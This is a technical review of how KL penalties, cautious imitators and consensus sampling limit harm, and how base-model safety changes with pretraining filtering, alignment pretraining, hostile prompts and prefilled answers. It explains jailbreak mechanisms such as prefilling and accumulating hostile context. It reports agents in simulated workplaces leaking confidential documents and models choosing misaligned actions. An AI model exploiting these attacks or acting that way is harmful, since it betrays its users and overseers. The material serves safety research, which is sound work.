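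Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies. Once a conversation contains several empty turns, the base model predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence. When Cohen and his co-authors retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same limit on total KL divergence, the share of empty teacher turns stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20 nats, although the average divergence per token had halved. A LessWrong discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, contains the similar intuition that a KL penalty keeps sentences natural but may do little to restrain long-term plans.

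GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old in 2024, then compared pairs of conversations. It judged the unoptimised base model to be the better teacher in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 88.7% with the 20-nat agents. It rated the 10-nat agents above the 20-nat agents in 82.3% of comparisons. The confidence intervals are about four percentage points either way, but with only three agents at each budget, they may understate how much results vary between training runs. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge, but this probably matters little for the 20-nat agents, since a teacher who ignores the student is easy to recognise as bad. It matters more for the 10-nat agents, whose conversations were less extreme.

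Cohen and his co-authors infer that the agents moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. A policy that always shows a certain behaviour has a KL divergence of at least log(1/q) from a distribution in which that behaviour has probability q. This bound is 10 nats when q is about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with nothing, but this is a guess about the training data. The inference is also weaker than it looks for the 10-nat agents, because they fell silent only some of the time. If an agent shows the behaviour in half of its conversations, the inference holds only if fewer than about one in two billion real conversations show it.

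The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an optimiser can redirect a predictive model towards simple behaviour that people rarely show while incurring only a small KL penalty. Cohen and his co-authors acknowledge that it does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also did not involve an unprecedented event or vary the amount of training data, and the worst behaviour it produced was rudeness from the teacher. Discarding the weakest agent was reasonable for studying what strong optimisation does, but the remaining runs can't show how often training gets that far.

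Stronger models could change the result in either direction. A better base model might give repeated silence less probability, while a better optimiser might find more efficient ways to exploit the remaining probability. Training practice has also changed. The paper's abstract describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents held close to a purely predictive base policy. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of RLHF but notes that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards follows different practices. Where developers loosen the penalty, the base model restrains the agent even less than it does in the theorem.

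### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and his co-authors propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a more cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which learns from a demonstrator while acting. This imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator from highest current weight to lowest, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

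To use invented numbers, suppose three equally likely hypotheses remain about how a trusted adviser would respond to the question about the barking dog.

| Answer | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the neighbour | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.50 |
| Buy earplugs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.417 | 0.35 |
| Leave poisoned meat | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0 |
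| Ask the adviser | – | – | – | – | 0.15 |

A Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses' predictions and recommends poisoned meat 3.3% of the time. If the reward model mistakenly scored that answer five points above the others, a tilt at β = 1 would raise its probability to 84%. The cautious imitator gives the answer zero probability because at least one plausible hypothesis excludes it, so no tilt can raise its probability above zero.

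The general guarantee follows from one inequality. If the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses that the imitator keeps, the lowest probability can't exceed the true one. For any policy π, replacing the true probabilities with lower ones can only increase the ratios inside the KL divergence, so

KL(π‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π‖trusted)

A policy within ten nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within ten nats of the trusted people. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the probability that the imitator keeps it at every step is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% when w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001.

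This corrects the direction of the error, but a loose budget can still greatly amplify any harm that the trusted people occasionally cause. The protection is complete only against things they would never do.

### What the caution costs

Asking for help takes people's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. With about half a million hypotheses, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, which was about 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. However, the true agent was always one of the hypotheses, and the task was tiny.

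The proven bound is far weaker than this result. For an imitator that chooses among |A| actions, the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is on average at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

This bound is finite, so questions become rarer over time. But in the restaurant example, the bound is about 10⁵⁰ if all hypotheses start with equal weight, while the actual sum can't have averaged more than about 487. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

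Some of this is unavoidable in the worst case. Commenting on Cohen's 2021 post about the imitator, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a set of N hypotheses in which only one is correct and, at each decision, at least one of the others disagrees with it. The imitator then has to make a query at all N decisions. The number of queries grows in inverse proportion to the prior probability of the true hypothesis, which would be astronomically small for a full description of a person. Cohen agreed that his own bound was even worse, but he thought the example unrealistic because he expected early observations to eliminate large fractions of the wrong hypotheses at once.

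Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a method that needs fewer questions for the case of two actions and deterministic hypotheses. Let ε be the total prior weight of malign hypotheses and δ a lower limit on that of the true one. The imitator acts without asking when the hypotheses that favour one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or when all the hypotheses agree. It needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion, that is about 1,000 questions instead of a billion. Christiano accepted the sketch for this case but thought that ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Nobody knows either weight, so *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* leaves open how many questions the imitator would need in practice.

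The method also fails if none of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator correctly, which is likely when the demonstrator is a real person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think that a close approximation might be enough but do not prove it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* says that no one knows how to compute such an imitator with a practical amount of computation. A small ensemble of trained models could stand in for the full set of hypotheses, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might not include the hypothesis that rules the catastrophe out.

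Caution also limits ability. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another pointed out that people can often judge a result, such as a chess program's win or a cure for malaria, even when they couldn't have produced the steps that led to it. Cohen and his co-authors accept part of this objection. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve.

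### Asking several models instead

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that developers can run with existing models. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Look up the probability that each model gives to this answer. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and return the answer with a probability equal to the result.
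3. If the answer is not returned, start again. After R failed rounds, give no answer.

The probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average probability that the s safest models give to harmful answers. With s = 1 and R = 1, each answer's probability is the lowest that any of the models gives it. This is the cautious imitator's rule for a fixed set of models, with silence instead of a request for help.

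Suppose that two of three models give a harmful answer one time in a billion and the third always does. With s = 2 and R = 30, the method returns a harmful answer at most three times in 100 million. Applying best-of-100 to its outputs would raise that limit to three in a million, because best-of-100 can't multiply any probability by more than 100.

The method often gives no answer when the safe models rarely agree. Their overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of the two probabilities they give. If the overlap is 0.2 and R = 30, the method gives no answer at most 4% of the time. For long texts, the overlap can be extremely small, even between harmless language models. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking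 acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excluding models that appear unsafe for the task.

Consensus helps most when the models have different faults, for example when someone has planted a hidden flaw in one of them. Imitators trained on similar data may all fail to rule out the same behaviour because the data lacks the evidence. If all three models gave a simple harmful action a probability of one in 1,000 in a new situation, their agreement would let it through, and 30 rounds could return it up to 3% of the time.

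## How safe are pretrained and supervised models as a base?

Reward tilts, quantilizers and consensus sampling all start from base models that give some probability to harmful outputs. Researchers have measured parts of that probability at different stages of training. The rates of harmful output depend on the prompt at least as much as on the stage, so it helps to separate harmless prompts, plain requests for something harmful, and hostile prompts, whose wording or surrounding text makes a harmful answer more likely.

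### Why a pretrained model imitates harmful writers

Web text includes threats, racist forum posts and guides to fraud as well as encyclopaedias. A pretrained model minimises its prediction error by giving each continuation roughly the probability it has in the data, whoever wrote it. One can picture the result as a mixture of writers:

π0(y|x) = Σ_k w_k(x) · π_k(y|x)

Here π_k is the distribution of texts from writers of type k, and w_k(x) is the probability that a writer of that type produced the prompt x. The model's harmful mass is then the average of the types' harmful masses, weighted by w_k(x).

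Suppose that 5% of the likely authors of a forum post are hostile and write something harmful 40% of the time, while everyone else does so 0.1% of the time. The harmful mass is then about 2.1%. If the post opens with an insult, hostile writers might make up 80% of its likely authors, which raises the harmful mass to 32%. The higher figure may be an accurate prediction of what people write.

If we treat the model as a mixture of writers, supervised training on an assistant's answers mainly changes the mixture weights, by selecting one speaker and one format. If it cut the odds of a hostile writer by a factor of 100, the probability of harmful text would fall to 0.12% for the ordinary post and 1.6% for the insulting one. Most of the 0.12% comes from rare lapses by ordinary writers, which changing the mixture weights does not remove.

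Training on examples can also change how the assistant behaves, sometimes in unintended ways. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared the supervised and preference-trained versions of OLMo 2, an openly released model. Preference training lengthened replies to short greetings from about 20 tokens to 34 and made bold type roughly six times as frequent.

### Harmful text at each stage of training

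*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tests pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two models by having them continue toxic and non-toxic texts. Perspective API, Google's automatic rater of toxic language, scored the continuations. The table gives the paper's "toxicity probability".

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
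| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Instruction tuning lowered toxicity in every comparison, but the prompt had a larger effect. Both instruction-tuned models were far more toxic after a toxic prompt than the pretrained models were after a non-toxic one.

These percentages are probably not harmful masses. Zhang and colleagues define the toxicity probability as an average toxicity score, but it can't be an average, because 98.8% is higher than the maximum score of 0.84 they report for the same model and prompts. It may be the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among several. With 25 continuations per prompt, for example, a share of 20% would correspond to a harmful mass of about 0.9%.

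Supervised training makes a model refuse plain harmful requests mainly if its examples include refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a case of this in a Portuguese-language model with a billion parameters. After supervised training, the model complied with harmful requests, and three attempts at direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, did not change this. DPO rewards a model for raising the probability of a refusal relative to the probability of a harmful answer. If a refusal starts with a probability of one in a billion, training can make it a thousand times more likely and its probability will still be only one in a million. That may be why the training statistics looked excellent while the answers stayed the same. The developers then turned to supervised training on safety examples.

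*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a model with 1.7 billion parameters produced harmful text after successive stages of training. After standard pretraining, it did so for 44% of harmful requests reworded as unfinished passages. The paper describes the rate on standard benchmarks of harmful requests as near zero after supervised training on ordinary conversations and on examples of refusing harmful requests. However, it also reports that further training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, nearly quadrupled the rate to 38.8%, which implies that the earlier rate was about 10%.

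Fine-tuning on the mathematics problems undid most of the safety training's measured effect on the same benchmarks. The 44% and the 38.8% don't show that it undid almost all of the effect, because they come from different prompts. A company that fine-tunes a supervised model on its own harmless data should therefore measure harm again afterwards.

A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when sampled many times or given hostile prompts. Angell and colleagues found harmful answers to most plain questions when they drew 10,000 answers from safety-trained Llama models. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters gave almost no harmful answers to harmful requests alone, but complied much more often when the requests included distracting additions. The effect was stronger in the larger model.

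### Unsafe answers that resemble the starting model

Some developers train models to reason about safety before they answer, hoping for a deeper change than a habit of refusing. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a prompt and written safety policies, reasons about how the policies apply, and answers. A student model then learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policies.

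Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six student models with up to 14 billion parameters on reasoning from seven teacher models. They tested the students on DAN and WildJailbreak, which contain hostile prompts, and on StrongREJECT, which consists of plain harmful questions. When they drew eight answers to each prompt, the students answered safely more than half the time on many prompts that had received an unsafe answer on a single draw.

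The unsafe answers tended to be closer to the starting model, the student before its training in safety reasoning. To measure closeness, Pathmanathan and Huang ran each answer through the student from before and after that training and compared the two versions' internal activations at the last token. They then returned the one of the eight answers whose activations differed most. This is best-of-8 with dissimilarity as the reward, and it needs no separate reward model.

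| Benchmark | Reduction after supervised training | Reduction after further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | 28.2% | 21.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 31.3% | 35.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 35.4% | 48.0% |

These are relative reductions in the attack success rate (the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer) compared with drawing one answer. A 30% reduction would turn a rate of 20% into 14%. The figures after reinforcement learning deserve more caution, because the same classifier, Llama Guard, provided the training reward and judged safety.

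In a reward tilt, staying close to the base model protects against errors in the reward. With this method, the answers closest to the starting model were the more dangerous ones, and keeping the students close to it would have preserved the fault that the training was meant to remove.

However, similarity is a weak signal of danger. If half of the answers to a prompt are unsafe, a perfect judge choosing among eight draws would return an unsafe one only when all eight are unsafe, which happens once in 256 times. Choosing unfamiliar answers also discards some of what the starting model did well. Accuracy fell by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Choosing the best internal layer for each model and benchmark reduced attack success by 42% to 56%, but Pathmanathan and Huang treat this as an upper limit because the choice relied on the test results.

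Every "base model" in the experiment was an instruction-tuned model, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so the experiment can't trace the unsafe answers back to pretraining. Applying the method to ordinary instruction tuning instead barely changed attack success (by between −0.5% and 2.3%). The similarity between the unsafe answers and the starting model's answers also doesn't prove that the starting model caused them. The students had learned a distinctive way of reasoning towards a refusal, so an answer that complied would resemble the starting model more closely whatever had caused it.

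### Removing dangerous knowledge from the data

If later training leaves so much in place, a developer might do better to change the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. One version removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main pretraining data and 9.4% of the data for a final, higher-quality phase. Another version ran a trained classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase and removed only 5.0% of that phase's data. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

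O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no loss of ability in other subjects.

The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time, since WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

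Harmful ability did return when the prompt contained the facts, and the filtered models answered questions about a relevant biology paper well when given its abstract. An agent that can search the web can therefore supply much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented the models from answering well even with the abstract. On its own, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after harmless fine-tuning, and no combination of defences held when a model was both fine-tuned on the subject and given the facts in the prompt.

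Filtering protects a reward-tilted model only if the reward also lacks the dangerous knowledge. On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, but a scorer that could recognize the right answer would find it among 16 guesses 99% of the time. Filtering protects much better against long instructions. If a procedure has 20 steps with four equally plausible options each, random guessing gets every step right about once in a trillion attempts. But a scorer that could judge unfinished procedures, as those in sequential Monte Carlo do, would need only a few guesses per step.

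Some developers filter more broadly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information and sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable content from the pretraining data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. Beam's developers relied on later training for the rest, training a separate copy of the model for safety and then merging its behaviour with that of a copy trained for ability.

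### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Filtering works less well against toxicity or a readiness to help with crimes, which don't depend on particular facts. Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models on different selections. They then gave all the models the same supervised training, which included refusals, and trained them on the mathematics problems. The attack success rates were measured after this last step.

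| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags marking harmful passages | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text made the outcome slightly worse, but rewriting it helped. One rewrite turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. The moral education texts explain why a request is harmful, in the style of an article or blog post. The tags can be used for steering, where the sampler looks one token ahead and discards the half of its candidates most likely to lead to a tag.

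The full method also lowered the pretrained model's rate of harmful outputs from 44% to 11%, before any supervised training. It required about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text but left scores on standard benchmarks about the same. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of requests that sounded harmful but weren't, although their introduction mentions a modest one.

The protection may not extend much beyond harmless fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from the same project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. A prompt containing several examples of harmful answers could also overcome the training. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

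*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models with up to 10% of their pretraining data from the forum 4chan ended up less toxic than models trained on clean data, once the researchers had steered both away from toxicity. The paper's explanation is that the toxic data gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to steer. A reward tilt doesn't use internal representations, so it may not share this benefit, and it would start from whatever toxic probability the extra data had added to the base model. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) tries to avoid adding that probability by letting a model learn from toxic text as context without training it to produce such text.

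The timing of safety interventions also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the interventions the same and varied when they began. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% to 60% of the training tokens often gave the most robust model. Starting at the beginning made models easier to steer during sampling. This second result is more relevant to anyone who plans to steer a model.

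### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

Pretraining data also contain a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model that answers as an AI assistant may draw on those descriptions. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting distribution of good and bad behaviour the alignment prior. This prior is the base distribution for the model when it speaks as an AI assistant.

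Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, such as designing its own successor. Each question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The questions came in two sets, and the researchers had generated thousands of training documents about situations similar to those in only one of them. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the misaligned action.

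| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so a rate of 45% may reflect confusion as much as a tendency to misbehave. The rise to 51% is weak evidence that stories of bad AI make models worse, especially since the other questions showed no change. The fall to 6% is much stronger evidence that good examples help, because it occurred on questions for which the models had seen no tailored documents.

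The difference remained after supervised training and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of aligned AI. The latter became slightly worse during supervised training and DPO. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples at that stage covered toxic text and dangerous requests, but not deception or power-seeking.

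Adding the stories only in the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer can apply the method to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but when the stories were included throughout pretraining, scores on two tests, one of science questions and one of physical common sense, fell by 11 points each. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance may account for part of any difference. The improvement persisted after further training on harmless data, but the stories did not prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful examples.

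### Harmful actions by agents

Choosing between two written options is much easier than acting as an agent, and Tice and colleagues' models were not capable enough to be tested with tools. Most available measurements of agents therefore come from aligned models. Typical tests place a model in a simulated workplace and give it a reason and a chance to do something harmful.

*AM-Bench* (2026) ran such tests on ten leading models. Grok 4.20 took harmful actions in 36.3% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 33.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero. Gemini 3 Flash reached 54.6% when a threat and an opportunity were both present. Without either, rates were close to zero, so a test on ordinary situations would have missed nearly all of the harm, as with toxic text.

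A model that refuses harmful requests may still take harmful actions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied models that had received supervised training followed by reinforcement learning on written principles, both meant to give them a particular character. None of the models gave a harmful answer to a plain harmful request. But in simulated workplaces, two models trained on rules took harmful actions, such as forwarding confidential documents to an outside address, in 9.6% and 6.5% of samples, compared with 2.4% for gpt-oss-20b, an openly released OpenAI model. A third model, whose rules came with the values behind them, took harmful actions in 3.7% of samples, which was not clearly different from the rate for gpt-oss-20b.

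Differences of this size matter more after a tilt. If a harmful action helps finish the task and so earns a bonus of 2β, a base rate of 2.4% becomes 15%, and a base rate of 9.6% becomes 44%.

### When is a supervised model safe enough?

A supervised model can be a reasonable base for a narrow task with low stakes. Suppose a shop uses a model to write 100,000 product descriptions a day, and one in 10,000 is offensive, which makes ten a day. If a toxicity classifier reliably scores offensive descriptions 5β lower than the rest, tilting reduces this to about one every two weeks. The shop writes all the prompts, a reward for accuracy doesn't favor offensive descriptions, and the worst outcome is an embarrassing web page that someone can correct.

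The same model would be less safe for answering complaints, because angry customers would write part of each prompt. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, toxic prompts made even the instruction-tuned models far more toxic. A task counts as narrow here only if outsiders can't add text to the prompt.

An agent meets almost none of the conditions that make the product descriptions safe. It reads web pages and emails that anyone may have written, and some of its actions can't be undone. It also acts many times in each task. If each of 200 actions has a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm, about 18% of tasks will include at least one harmful action. Supervised examples of refusing dangerous requests cover few of these situations, and a reward for finishing the task can favour a harmful shortcut.

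The worst results for agents come from aligned models, so they don't show that supervised models are any worse. A like-for-like comparison of agents at each stage of training is still missing. But the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 is a reason not to judge a base by the kind of training it has had. A developer who wants to build an agent on a supervised model would need to measure its harmful actions directly, in situations with a threat and an opportunity, and measure them again after any further fine-tuning.

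## How do adversarial prompts and prefilled answers change the base?

The tilt reweights π0(y|x), the base model's probabilities for one particular prompt, so whoever writes the prompt also chooses the starting distribution. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 10β between safe and harmful answers cut the probability of a harmful answer from one in 1,000 to about 4.5 in 100 million. If a hostile prompt raises the base model's probability of a harmful answer to 90%, the same tilt leaves about four harmful answers in 10,000, or 9,000 times as many. The caps for quantilizers and best-of-N are also multiples of the base model's probability of a harmful answer to the actual prompt. When that probability is 90%, even a cap of twice that amount exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out.

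### A prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study how far a prompt can push a model that behaves well without one. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. This is a two-part version of the mixture of writers described earlier. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model continues as P₋:

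w/(1 − w) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that P₋ is more likely to produce than P₊ therefore counts as evidence for P₋. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than d nats of evidence on average, however much text came before. (They write this quantity as β, which here stands for the strength of the tilt.) They also score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. Their main theorem is that, for any ε above zero, a prompt of

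(1/d) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

If P₋ has a weight of one in a million and each sentence adds 0.5 nats, the two components reach even odds after log(1,000,000)/0.5, or about 28 sentences. P₋ has 0.015% of the weight after ten sentences, 2.2% after 20, and 99.8% after 40, so a test with short prompts could miss the problem. The theorem guarantees a score within 0.1 of γ at 35 sentences. Making P₋ a thousand times rarer through training would add only 14 sentences to each of these lengths.

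With a reward tilt, it also takes a fixed number of extra sentences to reach even odds of harm. If P₋ gives only harmful answers, P₊ gives only safe ones, and the reward gap is 10β, the tilt subtracts 10 nats from the log odds of harm. Reaching even odds then takes 48 sentences instead of 28.

A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text, has a similar effect. Wolf and colleagues prove that the amount of hostile text needed to overcome a protective prompt grows at most roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own safe replies also count as evidence for P₊, so a user who adds only a little hostile text in each turn may make no progress.

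For best-of-N, Wolf and colleagues give a bound on prompt length that is only log(N)/d sentences longer, even if the reward measures behaviour perfectly. At d = 0.5 nats per sentence, drawing 100 answers would require about nine more sentences. But the theorem is too strong as stated, because it assumes only that P₋ behaves badly on average, and best-of-N returns the best of its draws. If a quarter of the answers from P₋ scored +1 and the rest −1, their average would be −0.5, yet best-of-100 with a perfect reward would almost always find a good one, however long the prompt. The conclusion holds if every answer from P₋ is bad.

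### How well do real models fit the assumptions?

A non-zero probability of a behaviour doesn't guarantee that a long enough prompt can elicit it, though people often summarise the main theorem that way. The theorem also relies on assumptions about P₋. If a model makes each sentence harmful with a probability of one in a million, regardless of what came before, harm has a non-zero probability but no prompt can make it likelier. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it requires a component with a fixed weight that keeps misbehaving, and the model has only isolated lapses.

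Pretrained models probably come closer to the assumption, because a hostile author tends to stay hostile for a whole document. Aligned models may deviate from it more, because training on hostile prompts paired with refusals may make a model more wary as hostile text accumulates. The theorem also requires that P₋ keep misbehaving after every possible prompt, which is a strong assumption about any part of a real model.

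The limited length of real prompts is less of an obstacle. A context window of a million tokens holds about 50,000 sentences of 20 tokens, which is enough to overcome a weight of one in a million even if each sentence contributes only 0.0003 nats.

Nobody can extract P₋ from a trained network, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat (an aligned model) fine-tuned on statements expressing a disagreeable personality. The copy and the original differed by about 20 nats per sentence. When the original received text written by the copy, its behaviour converged towards the copy's, with a turning point at about three sentences on the fitted curve. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

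Statements about one's own personality are a mild kind of harm, and a copy fine-tuned on a narrow set of them will write very distinctive text, so twenty nats per sentence is probably high for other behaviours. Some prompts do carry evidence on that scale, though. The plain rewording that multiplied Phi-4's odds of a harmful answer by 250,000 was equivalent to 12.4 nats.

Wolf and colleagues also ran the experiment with statements opposing immigration, and repeated both versions with a pretrained model. For both behaviours, the evidence per sentence was about a fifth as large in the pretrained model. They suggest that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour and so easier to bring back. To use invented numbers, if training cut w from 1% to one in ten million but raised d from 4 to 20, reaching even odds would take 0.8 sentences instead of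 1.2, even though bad behaviour without a prompt had become 100,000 times rarer. Wolf and colleagues leave their suggestion as a conjecture, and two behaviours are too few to settle it.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora et al., 2024) tested the idea of a prior and accumulating evidence more directly. It used supervised fine-tuning or DPO to suppress a behaviour, then tried to restore it with examples in the prompt. A formula based on Bayes' rule accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, in these controlled experiments and in instruction-tuned models. This supports treating safety training as lowering the prior on a behaviour, which enough context can outweigh, but it doesn't prove that a model contains separate components.

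### Prefilling as conditioning

Prefilling means supplying the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. In terms of probability, it conditions the base model on a prefix. If h is a harmful answer and its first k tokens are already there, the factor for those tokens drops out of

π0(h|x) = π0(first k tokens|x) · π0(rest|x, first k tokens)

Suppose the opening of a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, and the rest follows it half of the time. The full answer then has a probability of one in two million without prefilling and 50% when the opening is prefilled. Even if the opening has zero probability, for example because of truncation, that gives no protection when someone else supplies it.

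How much harm follows depends on how much safety training changed the rest of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it had changed little. They compared pretrained and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The KL divergence between the versions was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

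In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues tested this shortcut by making the pretrained models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of instructions that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making that opening more likely.

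The reverse also happened. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers on its own in their test, but with harmful openings of increasing length it often continued them:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

### Why training stays near the start

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that gives a model little practice in recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. RLHF rewards the model for its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

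*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a theorem about gradient descent. Under a condition on how the model continues text, supervised fine-tuning and DPO produce only small gradients at late positions, so the probabilities there stay close to the starting model's. Each update roughly preserves the condition, so the effect persists over a fixed number of updates.

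The tilted distribution itself has some of the same character. Prefilling a tilted model gives

π(rest|x, prefix) ∝ π0(rest|x, prefix) · exp(r(x, prefix + rest)/β)

If every continuation of the prefix is equally bad, the rewards are equal and the tilt leaves the base model's continuation unchanged. Concentrating the change at the opening can therefore keep the KL penalty smallest. But if the base model turns back to a refusal 1% of the time, and the reward for such answers is 10β higher, the exact tilt raises that share to 99.6%. A sampler can find this correction because it scores continuations of the prefix it was given, whereas RLHF may never have trained on that prefix.

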